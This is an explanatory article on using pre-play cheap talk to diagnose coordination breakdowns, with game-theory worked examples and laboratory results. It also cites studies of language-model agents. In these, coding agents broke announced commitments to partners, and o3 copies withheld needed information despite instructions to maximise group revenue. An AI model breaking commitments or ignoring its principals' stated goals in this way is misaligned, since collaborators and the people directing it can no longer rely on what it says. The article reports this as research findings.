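# Using pre-play communication to find out why coordination broke down

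## Why players fail to coordinate, and what a message could reveal

Pre-play communication is the exchange of messages between players before each takes an action that affects the others. The players may be people, firms, countries or computer programs. Economists have studied such communication in laboratory games since the 1980s, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers ran similar experiments on agents built from large language models. It can help diagnose a coordination breakdown, in which the players end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. Breakdowns can have quite different causes, which are rarely clear from the outcome alone. An experimenter can let the players talk first, or take away a channel they already have, and see whether the outcome changes.

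In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI coding agents two features to add to the same program. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the code, but the two could write to each other. In one run, the first agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where the new code would go. The first agent then worked as if its partner's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

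An observer who sees only a broken merge cannot tell why it happened. Each agent may have doubted that the other would do as announced, and hedged. Each may have wanted the design that suited its own feature. Or one of them may have been unable to work out how the two pieces fitted together. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. These are judgements made from transcripts, and the categories do not match the three explanations one to one. For example, an agent may break a promise because it prefers something else or because it is unable to keep it.

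Coordination can break down because of strategic uncertainty, conflicting interests or incapacity. Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what the other players will do, even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, give bank runs as an example: depositors can know everything about the bank and still fear each other's withdrawals. Interests conflict when the payoffs lead players to prefer different outcomes, or let them gain by departing from an agreed one. Incapacity means that an agent cannot work out, communicate or carry out the right action, whatever it wants or expects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly uses "miscoordination" for agents that share the same objectives and "conflict" for agents whose objectives differ, and treats incompetence separately.

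Incapacity is easy to overlook, because the usual theory assumes that players can find their best choice. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, show how misleading that can be. They put ten copies of one language model in a game where each copy needed information that the others held. Sharing cost nothing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the achievable total and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 6%, two bad results that look much alike. Then the experimenters had software answer every request truthfully. The o3 groups rose to 95%, so they had been able to do the work but had not been sending one another what they needed. GPT-4.1-mini managed only 14% with the same help. (The o3 case is awkward for any tidy scheme, since withholding earned the agents nothing either.)

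### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists describe an interaction with a payoff table. The rows are one player's options, the columns are the other's, and each cell lists both players' payoffs, the row player's first. Both players choose at the same time. The payoffs should include everything a player cares about. If they include only money, a player who also cares about the other person may sensibly choose what looks like the worse option.

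An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many options has at least one, if players may choose at random. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and many games have several. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's Nobel memorial prize in economics, credits Schelling with observing that almost all real interactions mix common and conflicting interests. The four small games below mix them in different proportions.

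### Four games

In the stag hunt, two hunters must each decide in the morning what to go after. A stag takes both of them. Either can catch rabbits alone, and catches slightly more without competition. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use these payoffs, from an example by Aumann:

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

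The game has two equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but they may fail to reach it if either doubts that the other will hunt stag. Let *p* be the probability Artemis assigns to Calliope hunting stag. Artemis then earns 9*p* on average from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p* from hunting rabbits. Stag is the better choice only if 9*p* > 7 + *p*, or *p* > 7/8.

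Artemis must therefore be almost sure that Calliope will hunt stag before doing the same. If Calliope hunts stag, chasing rabbits earns Artemis 1 less than joining the hunt, but if Calliope chases rabbits, hunting stag alone earns Artemis 7 less than chasing them too. An even chance is far too low, since stag would then earn 4.5 on average and rabbits 7.5. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play this game for ten times these payoffs, with no messages and a new partner drawn each round. They chose stag 29% of the time. Both players hunted stag in only 17% of the pairings, and both chased rabbits in 60%.

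Dal Bó and colleagues express the same threshold as the largest chance of being let down at which stag is still worth hunting, which is 1/8 in this game. They pooled eight earlier experiments without communication, covering 970 participants, and 1/8 was the smallest margin in the data. Participants hunted stag more often when this margin was wider, and the relationship grew stronger with practice. But among games with margins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag in the eighth round still ranged from 0% to 90%, so the threshold shows how fragile the good outcome is but doesn't predict how often a given group will reach it.

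Players' doubts about each other can also reinforce one another. Schelling imagined a householder with a gun meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid of being shot.

Players can face strategic uncertainty without being nervous, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which one language model was trained on American driving rules, which have drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same aim, and each followed a good rule.

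Players in battle of the sexes disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers a prize fight and Chris prefers the opera. Suppose each gets 3 from an evening together at their favourite, 1 from an evening together at the other place, and 0 from an evening apart.

| | Chris: fight | Chris: opera |
|---|---|---|
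| **Pat: fight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: opera** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This game contains both kinds of difficulty, uncertainty and conflict. Either meeting is an equilibrium, and neither player knows which one the other is heading for. If Pat were certain that Chris was going to the opera, Pat would go too. But each also wants the other to give way. In the remaining equilibrium, where they have no way to settle this, each chooses their own favourite three times in four. They then meet only 3/8 of the time and earn 3/4 each on average, less than the 1 that either would get by giving in. An observer who finds Pat alone at the fight and Chris alone at the opera therefore cannot tell whether they misread each other or were both holding out.

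Chicken has a larger share of conflict. The 2005 prize paper tells it as a dispute between two countries over territory, in which each can mobilise its army or refrain. Small numbers that fit the story are these:

| | B: mobilise | B: refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **A: mobilise** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A: refrain** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Coordination breaks down when both countries mobilise. Certainty about the other side would prevent this, since a country that knows its rival will mobilise does better to stay home. But certainty would also undermine mutual restraint, because a country that knows its rival will stay home gains by mobilising. In the two equilibria without randomisation, exactly one country mobilises, and each country prefers the one in which it does. If they cannot settle who yields, each mobilises with probability 1/2, so both mobilise one time in four. Payoffs also affect this risk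 in a way that information cannot replace. Raising the payoff to the country that yields from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance that each mobilises to 2/5 and the chance that both do to 16%.

That leaves the prisoner's dilemma, where better knowledge of the other player's move is no help at all.

| | Other: cooperate | Other: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

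A player who defects earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and earn 1 each, although both would prefer to cooperate and earn 2 each. With these payoffs, the only obstacle to cooperation is a conflict of interest, because each player gains by defecting when the other cooperates.

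### What cheap talk can change

Messages that players send before they choose are called cheap talk if they bind no one and do not change payoffs. Artemis might tell Calliope the night before that she means to hunt stag, but she remains free to go after rabbits. Her message can still have large effects, because it can change what Calliope expects and therefore what Calliope does.

A costless message can change players' expectations but not their payoffs. In the stag hunt, a message that raises Calliope's confidence that her partner will hunt stag from one half to 95% makes stag the better choice, worth 8.55 against 7.95 for rabbits. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better at any level of confidence. So if two parties fail to coordinate without a channel but succeed with one, strategic uncertainty looks like the cause. If they still fail, conflicting interests become a more likely explanation.

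Charness's experiment fits this well. When one hunter in each pair could first mark a slip of paper with an intended action, the share of stag choices in the game above went from 29% to 91%. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips, 79% of senders announced cooperation, and players cooperated in just 10% of their choices. (Whether Calliope ought to believe the slip is a further puzzle, since Artemis would like her to hunt stag in either case.)

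Engineers of multi-agent systems often assume the same. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, treats miscoordination as a technical failure that clear communication standards and shared conventions can reduce. It attributes conflict to the agents' own utilities, so such measures do not remove it.

If talking fixes a coordination failure, uncertainty may have caused it, but that inference is a hypothesis that experiments have to test before anyone uses it as a rule. Two interpretations of such a result need particular care.

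Talk may have worked for another reason. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's survey of the experimental literature, reports fairly strong agreement that communication raises cooperation in social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, although messages limited to naming an action do little. According to Agranov, talk makes the others' behaviour easier to predict and draws attention to norms of decent conduct. Farrell and Rabin add that people playing for moderate stakes seem to want to cooperate as long as the other player does. If guilt takes 2 off the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, the 3 in the table becomes a 1, cooperating is the better choice whenever the other player cooperates with probability above 1/2, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Talk might then have reduced real uncertainty about the other player in a game whose printed payoffs were wrong. Or talk might have produced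 the guilt and so changed the game.

Language models may also fail to coordinate through incapacity. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play repeated games. One of these, Harmony, contains no dilemma, because one action pays more whatever the partner does and both players do best when both choose it. Doubt about the partner is therefore no reason to choose the other action. Yet without messages, both players switched action every round in 591 of 600 pairs of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. When each agent could send a sentence before play, the four models together chose the better action more often in every game, by at least 18 percentage points. The problem that messages reduced in Harmony was not strategic uncertainty in the game theorists' sense, and it looks closer to incapacity. *Strategic Communication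 and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports the reverse of the expected pattern, with communication consistently helping agents in the prisoner's dilemma but not in battle of the sexes, though the latter result rests on fewer runs.

A finding that communication did not improve the outcome also needs careful interpretation. Khatua and colleagues ran their coding tasks with and without a message tool. The tool reduced clashing edits for four of the five models they tested, but it did not significantly change how often any model's finished code passed its tests. Conflicting interests would produce such a result, but so would agents that cannot do the task, or that discuss which lines to edit and never what the code should do. Players may also ignore messages. Farrell and Rabin point out that this is always consistent with equilibrium, because if nobody listens, nobody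 has a reason to say anything meaningful.

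## Predicting whether an announced intention will be believed

In a babbling equilibrium, players ignore all messages. Such an equilibrium exists however well the players' interests agree. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria cannot remove it, because they depend only on payoffs and every costless message has the same direct effect on payoffs.

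Farrell and Rabin think that players who share a language will not behave like this. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An experimenter can use the payoff table to answer the same question before anyone plays, and so predict what effect a communication channel should have in that game. In some games it should have no effect, so finding none would not be surprising.

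### Two tests of a message

A message about the sender's own plans is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. A payoff table shows whether a message meets each condition. The message "I will do X" is self-committing if X is the sender's best choice against the listener's best reply to X, so that X and the reply form an equilibrium. The message is not self-signalling if a sender who has secretly settled on Y does better when the listener prepares for X than when the listener prepares for Y, because that sender gains by lying.

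In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" is not self-committing, because the sender does better by defecting whatever the listener does. It is not self-signalling either, because the sender wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the sender plans to.

In battle of the sexes, Pat's announcement "I'm going to the fight" is credible for two reasons. If Chris believes it and goes to the fight, Pat earns 3 by going too and 0 by going to the opera, so Pat has reason to follow through. If Pat planned to go to the opera instead, Pat would want Chris there too, and so would have no reason to lie.

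In the stag hunt and in chicken, the tests give different results. If Artemis says "I will hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, Calliope hunts stag. Artemis then earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by chasing rabbits, so the promise is self-committing. But even if she had already decided to chase rabbits, Artemis would want Calliope to believe the promise, because she earns 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when both chase rabbits. In chicken, the threat "we will mobilise" is also self-committing. A rival that believes the threat will refrain, and the country that made it then earns 3 by mobilising and 2 by refraining. But a country that doesn't intend to mobilise also wants its rival to believe the threat, since it earns 2 if the rival refrains and 1 if the rival mobilises.

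### Aumann's argument about the stag hunt

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this flaw makes the promise to hunt stag worthless. To see why a careful Artemis might lie, suppose she thinks Calliope will act on her message with probability *q* and will otherwise chase rabbits. If Artemis promises stag and keeps her word, she earns 9*q* on average. If she promises stag and chases rabbits, she earns 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + *q*. If she admits that she is after rabbits, she earns 7. Whenever *q* is above 0 and below 7/8, she does best by promising stag and breaking the promise.

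The message is the same whether or not Artemis means it, so Calliope learns nothing from it. If she was less than 7/8 sure of Artemis before the message, she still is afterward. Charness (1998) quotes Aumann as saying that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but they still expect talk to help the hunters a good deal. They rely mostly on a comparison with price-fixing. Suppose two competing firms would both profit from producing less, and one proposes that each cut its output. If each firm threatens to return to its old output if the other cheats, the agreement can be an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because the proposer would earn high profits for a time if its rival cut output alone. On Aumann's view such proposals should be harmless, yet antitrust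 law discourages competitors from discussing their prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally support the law's position.

That is evidence that talk works, but it does not show where Aumann's reasoning fails. The weak point is probably *q*. Artemis lies only if she expects her message to fail more than one time in eight. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she hunts stag, and Calliope is right to believe her. The payoffs support either expectation, so the disagreement comes down to what players think talk usually does, and that varies with the players. (The hunters in Charness's experiment sided with Farrell and Rabin.)

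Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, reached Aumann's conclusion from the weak assumption that a listener may ignore a message or believe it, but never takes it to mean the opposite. Lo then eliminated, round by round, every strategy that could never do better than some other strategy and might do worse. In battle of the sexes, this eliminates lies first, because a speaker who plans to go to one place cannot gain by naming the other. A listener who knows this believes the message, so the speaker names their favourite place and both go there. In an investment game built like the stag hunt, the procedure first eliminates the message "I will not invest", because the speaker wants the partner to invest whatever the speaker plans to do. Every speaker then says "I will invest", so the listener learns nothing, and the procedure stops with all four outcomes still possible.

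*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) gives an example in which a speaker can have a reason to lie. Two firms each decide whether to invest, and each gets 100 back only if both do. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. Without talk nobody invests, because the second firm expects at best 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10. Now suppose the first firm can announce its cost. Whether the second firm can believe it depends on a small side effect that each firm's investment has on the other. If the effect is a loss of 1, a high-cost firm does not want its partner to invest, so it tells the truth, and both firms invest whenever the first firm's cost is low. If the effect is a gain of 1, a high-cost firm wants its partner to invest, so it claims to have a low cost.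 The second firm then cannot trust the claim, and nobody ever invests. Changing the effect from −1 to +1 therefore makes joint investment better for both firms but prevents them from achieving it through talk.

In practice, Aumann's objection matters most when there is a serious chance that the speaker has already settled on the bad action, and when such a speaker would still want the listener to believe the promise.

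### When both players speak

Messages in battle of the sexes pass both tests, but this is enough to predict the outcome only when one player talks. If Pat says "fight" and Chris says "opera", each message is credible on its own, but together they don't tell the players where to meet. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out what simultaneous announcements can still achieve. In his example, two firms are considering a market with room for only one, and they settle who enters when one announces "in" and the other announces "out".

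In the model Crawford describes, both players announce a plan at the same moment. If the two announcements form an equilibrium, the players carry them out. If not, they ignore the announcements and guess, as they would have done without talk. Both players are equally ready to insist, because nothing marks one of them as the person who should give way.

With the payoffs of 3 and 1 used earlier, guessing brings Pat and Chris together 37.5% of the time and earns each of them 0.75. Now add one round of announcements, and let *r* be the probability that each announces their own favourite. If Pat says "fight", Chris says "fight" too with probability 1 − *r*, and Pat earns 3. Otherwise they are back to guessing. If Pat says "opera", Chris says "opera" with probability *r*, and Pat earns 1. Pat's average earnings are:

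- from saying "fight": 3(1 − *r*) + 0.75*r* = 3 − 2.25*r*
- from saying "opera": *r* + 0.75(1 − *r*) = 0.75 + 0.25*r*

In equilibrium Pat must be willing to make either announcement, so the two have equal expected payoffs. This gives *r* = 0.9, meaning each player announces their favourite 90% of the time. The announcements match 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. In the other 82% the players guess, and 37.5% of those guesses succeed. They therefore meet 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.375 = 48.75% of the time, and each earns 0.975 on average.

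Additional rounds help only slightly. If the players can try again after a failed first round, each initially insists 98.8% of the time, because giving way is less urgent, and average earnings rise to 0.9997. However many rounds they have, average earnings never exceed 1 and their chance of meeting never exceeds one half. A coin toss would bring them together every time and earn each of them 2 on average. Farrell and Rabin point out that players could imitate a coin toss just by talking, for instance by each calling "odd" or "even" and choosing the venue by whether the calls match, but they doubt that people would do so unprompted.

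If only Pat speaks, Pat says "fight", Chris believes it, and they meet every time. Pat earns 3 and Chris earns 1. Even Chris's payoff is slightly higher than the 0.975 Chris would earn if both made one round of announcements.

An experimenter who lets both players talk should therefore expect a modest effect in this game. Detecting a rise from 37.5% to 48.75% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect) takes about 300 pairs who can talk and 300 who can't. With fewer pairs, the experimenter could easily miss the effect and attribute the breakdown to the wrong cause. Letting only one player talk produces a much larger effect.

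The effect of mutual talk also depends on how much the players disagree. If an evening at the favourite place is worth 1.1 instead of 3, one round of announcements raises the chance of meeting from 50% to 75%, and unlimited rounds would raise it to about 95%. Farrell found that even slight conflict rules out complete coordination.

These results depend on the model's assumptions about payoffs and information. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, observes that the firm that stays out must prefer a market with its rival in it to an empty one, which is an unusual assumption about competitors. In battle of the sexes, the corresponding assumption is that the player who gives way still earns 1. Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, showed that firms with private information can use talk to reach an efficient outcome in every circumstance, and that more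 such outcomes are possible when firms speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

These theories credit players with a great deal of reasoning about each other. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, doubt that people facing a game for the first time reason like that, and illustrate the doubt with a game in which the row player can take a safe 10 or try for 11:

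| | Column: high | Column: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: high** | 11, 11 | 0, 10 |
| **Row: low** | 10, 10 | 10, 9 |

The column player always earns more from "high", so a row player who is certain of facing a rational opponent should choose "high" and needs no message. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to refuse to risk 10 to gain 1, but to feel better about the risk if the column player first says "high".

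Ellingsen and Östling instead use the level-*k* model, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player picks an action at random and, if allowed to speak, announces it truthfully. A level-1 player makes the best choice against a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best choice against a level-1 player, and so on. Experiments mostly find players at levels one to three, and level 0 mainly describes how other players expect their opponents to behave. Ellingsen and Östling also assume that players who gain nothing by lying tell the truth.

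Suppose Artemis speaks before a stag hunt with Calliope. At level 1 she assumes her partner acts at random, which makes stag worth 4.5 and rabbits worth 7.5, so she chases rabbits and says so. At level 2 or above she expects Calliope to believe her, so she says "stag" and hunts stag. Calliope follows the message at every level. If half of all players are at level 1, then half the pairs hunt stag and half chase rabbits, and partners always make the same choice. Without talk, everyone chases rabbits.

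When both hunters speak, a level-1 player plans to follow the partner's message but does not yet know what it will be, and so announces something at random. Higher-level players say "stag" and hunt it whatever they hear. Only pairs of level-1 players can fail to hunt stag together, and all four outcomes are equally likely for them. With half the players at level 1, about 81% of pairs now hunt stag, and average earnings rise from 8 to 8.25. Two-way talk beats one-way talk here as long as fewer than two thirds of the players are at level 1. The ranking is reversed in battle of the sexes, where one speaker produces perfect coordination but two speakers can send conflicting messages.

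Even so, the model predicts more benefit from two-way talk in battle of the sexes than Farrell's does. If a third of the players are at each of levels one, two and three, pairs meet 44% of the time without talk and 72% of the time when both speak, because players at different levels often happen to choose compatible actions. The result is sensitive to the mix. If all the players were at level two, they would never meet, because each would insist on their own favourite. Crawford's *Let's Talk It Over* (2017) redid Farrell's analysis with players of this kind and also reached very different conclusions about how effective talk is.

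In groups of more than two, messages may not lead to coordination unless everyone sends one. Suppose everyone picks a number and does best by matching the lowest number picked, while all prefer that number to be high. If every member sends a message, players who reason at least two steps all choose the highest number. Ellingsen and Östling note that this result no longer follows if one member stays silent, because a level-1 player, who reasons only one step, has no idea what the silent member will do. Letting all but one participant send messages may therefore not test whether communication helps.

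In this model, a level-1 player facing the chicken table used earlier expects 1.5 whether it mobilises or refrains, and Ellingsen and Östling set such ties aside. If the payoff from mutual restraint is slightly above 2, a level-1 speaker announces restraint and gives way, while higher-level speakers threaten and mobilise. Whether the speaker gives way or mobilises, one-way talk leaves exactly one country mobilised, which can lower average payoffs where mutual restraint was already common.

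The model's predictions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that players slightly prefer to be honest, without which talk has no effect in any of these games. The second is that a level-2 Artemis is certain that Calliope is listening. If she thought there was more than a one in four chance that Calliope would act at random, her best plan would be to say "stag" and chase rabbits, as Aumann feared. The model also implies that players in the prisoner's dilemma will honestly announce that they are about to defect, whereas most of Charness's senders promised to cooperate.

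The table gives the predictions for the four games with the payoffs used so far. The third and fourth columns differ in whether a message must be self-signalling before the listener believes it. The last column assumes a third of the players at each of levels one, two and three. When both players speak in battle of the sexes and chicken, the third column uses Farrell's rules. Under these rules, both countries in chicken threaten to mobilise and then guess, because guessing is worth 1.5 and giving way only 1.

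| Game | Who speaks | Self-committing is enough | Must be self-signalling too | Level-*k* players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | One | Both hunt stag | No change | Both hunt stag unless the speaker is at level 1 |
| Stag hunt | Both | Both hunt stag | No change | Both hunt stag unless both are at level 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | One | Always meet, at the speaker's favourite | Same | Same |
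| Battle of the sexes | Both | Meet 48.75% of the time, up from 37.5% | Same | Meet 72% of the time, up from 44% |
| Chicken | One | Speaker mobilises, listener refrains | No change | Exactly one mobilises, the speaker if above level 1 |
| Chicken | Both | No change | No change | Exactly one mobilises 72% of the time |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One or both | No change | No change | No change |

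## Predicting how much private information talk can carry

In the stag hunt and the other three games, both players know every payoff, and a message can only announce a plan. Other breakdowns happen because one player knows something the other needs to know. In Baliga and Morris's example, a firm alone knew its own cost, and the listener could believe either everything or nothing. When the private information is a quantity, such as a cost or a forecast, a listener can also believe part of it.

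Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much private information talk can carry. In their model, a sender learns a fact, called the state, and sends a receiver a message that does not itself affect either player's payoff. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The two have different ideal actions, and in the standard example the sender's is always higher than the receiver's by the same amount, the bias *b*.

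Suppose a department's project needs between nothing and £1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the department knows how much. Head office sets the budget and wants it to match the need, while the department wants *b* more than it needs. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wanted. All amounts are in millions of pounds, so a bias of *b* = 1/20 means £50,000.

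### Why a vague claim can be credible

If head office believed every figure, a department that needed £400,000 would ask for £450,000. Head office would learn to subtract £50,000, the department would add £100,000 to make up for it, and the figures would soon mean very little. The department does not reveal its exact need in any equilibrium of this model, however small the bias.

A rough claim can be credible because exaggerating it would get the sender more than it wants. Suppose the department reports only which of several ranges its need falls in, and head office pays the midpoint of that range. A department in the low range would like a little more than it needs, but claiming the next range up would get it far more than it wants.

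For this to work, the ranges have to be the right size. A department whose need lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the budgets for the ranges on either side, since otherwise departments just to one side of the boundary would misreport. Its ideal budget is *b* above the boundary, so that ideal must lie halfway between the two budgets, which are the midpoints of the ranges. If the lower range has width *w* and the upper one width *v*, the midpoints are *w*/2 below the boundary and *v*/2 above it, and the point halfway between them is (*v* − *w*)/4 above it. Setting this equal to *b* gives *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it, and the department's reports are vaguest when its need is highest.

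If there are *N* ranges and the narrowest has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, an equilibrium with *N* ranges exists only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

With a bias of 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three ranges are possible. Their widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. Head office pays about £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000, depending on which range the department reports. A department that needs £450,000 would like £500,000, and it truthfully reports the middle range because £300,000 is closer to £500,000 than £733,000 is.

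Without any message, head office would pay £500,000 every time, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833. Three ranges reduce this to 0.0159, which brings the typical miss down from £289,000 to £126,000. The department gains too, because its expected loss falls from 0.0858 to 0.0184. It would lose only 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth, and head office would prefer that as well. Crawford points out that senders can lose in this way because they cannot commit. So even a small conflict of interest can cause a coordination breakdown.

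### Reading the conflict from a partial effect

Two ranges are possible only if 4*b* < 1. Once the bias reaches 1/4, nothing the department says is credible, and only babbling remains. Below that point talk loses its value gradually, as these figures for the most informative equilibrium show:

| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Receiver's expected squared error | Share of the error that talk removes |
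|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

A channel that helps only partly can therefore be used to estimate how far the parties' interests differ. If it removes about 63% of the receiver's error, the model implies that their interests differ by about a tenth of the range of possible states. This estimate is rough even if players behave exactly as the model assumes.

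One reason is that the table gives the bias as a fraction of the range the receiver is uncertain about. If head office already knows that the project needs between £400,000 and £600,000, the same £50,000 bias is a quarter of that range, and talk can't convey any more information. An experimenter who gives the receiver good background information may therefore find that talk has no effect, even between parties who mostly agree.

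Players may also settle on a worse equilibrium than the best one. With a bias of 0.05, they might use only two ranges, with the boundary at 0.4 and an error of 0.0233. An observer who assumed they were making the most of their messages would estimate the bias from this error as 0.073. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give some reason to expect the informative equilibria. If players use monotonic strategies, so that higher messages go with higher states and higher actions, then under a standard condition only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

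The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message from sender to receiver. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) showed that a long conversation raises payoffs when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35, so two parties who can talk back and forth may convey some information even when a single message could not.

An experimenter who replaces private messages with public ones can also change the effect of talk without changing anyone's interests. Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey, also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, describes a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which a sender would mislead each of two listeners in private but tells them both the truth in public, because a lie that gains something from one listener loses more with the other. Battaglini and Makarov found this in the laboratory, and also the opposite, where adding a second listener ruined honest communication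 with the first.

### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. Four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds with changing partners. The state was one of four numbers, and a sender could name any unbroken run of them. Messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart. Receivers' actions also matched the state less often, but this drop was only weakly visible between neighbouring levels of conflict and much clearer between distant ones. A modest difference in bias is therefore hard to detect even in a laboratory.

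Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a sharper version with students in Los Angeles, never pairing the same two people more than once. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the state, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the state by *d*, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

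Because the states are two apart, a sender with *d* = 0.5 has no reason to lie, since claiming the next state up would overshoot by 1.5. At *d* = 1.2, the most informative equilibrium only separates states 1 and 3 from the rest. At 2 it only separates state 1, and at 4 messages reveal nothing. Cai and Wang compared these predictions with two correlations in their data, one between the state and the sender's message and one between the state and the receiver's action:

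| *d* | State and message, predicted | State and message, actual | State and action, predicted | State and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Both correlations fell as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, messages revealed more about the state than they would in the best equilibrium. Economists call this over-communication. Receivers also relied on the messages too much. At *d* = 4 they earned 65.8 points a round on average, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5.

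Over-communication makes the messages an unreliable guide to the bias. If an experimenter saw the correlation of 0.73 without knowing that *d* was 2, the closest prediction would be 0.75, for *d* = 1.2. The correlation of 0.39 at *d* = 4 is likewise closest to the prediction for *d* = 2. In both cases the experimenter would think the players' interests were much closer than they really were.

The receivers' actions are a better guide. For the three larger biases, the actual correlation between state and action is closest to the right prediction. This is partly luck, because over-communication and poorly matched responses partly cancelled out. At *d* = 0.5 even the actions are misleading. Players' mistakes lowered the correlation to 0.88, almost exactly the prediction for *d* = 1.2, so mistakes can look like a mild conflict of interest.

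A message can also be informative without being true. When senders with *d* = 4 reported a 5, the state was 1 in 44% of cases. A sender in state 1 wants the receiver to choose 5, and many evidently named the choice they wanted. Cai and Wang explain this with a version of the level-*k* model in which level-0 senders are honest and level-0 receivers believe them. Level-1 senders name the action they want, level-1 receivers subtract the bias, and senders at the next level exaggerate further. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their participants to a type. If they are right, how informative messages are depends on the mix of reasoners as well as on the bias, and an experimenter who sees only the messages cannot separate the two effects.

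A preference for telling the truth, another possible explanation, seems to account for little of senders' honesty. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, had two participants in the same role advise each other on how to play, which revealed their beliefs about the opponent. Most honest senders were making their best choice given those beliefs, which were often wrong. Honesty in a separate task with no other player did little to predict honesty in the game. Concern for the opponent's earnings doesn't seem to be the reason either, since it didn't matter whether participants knew that a round would count toward their opponent's pay.

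Practice does not reliably remove over-communication. Cai and Wang saw no clear trend over 31 rounds, and Blume and colleagues describe a game in which over-communication was still present in the last 5 of 40 rounds. They also describe a game by Minozzi and Woon in which two senders had secret biases, and there exaggeration grew over time and communication unravelled.

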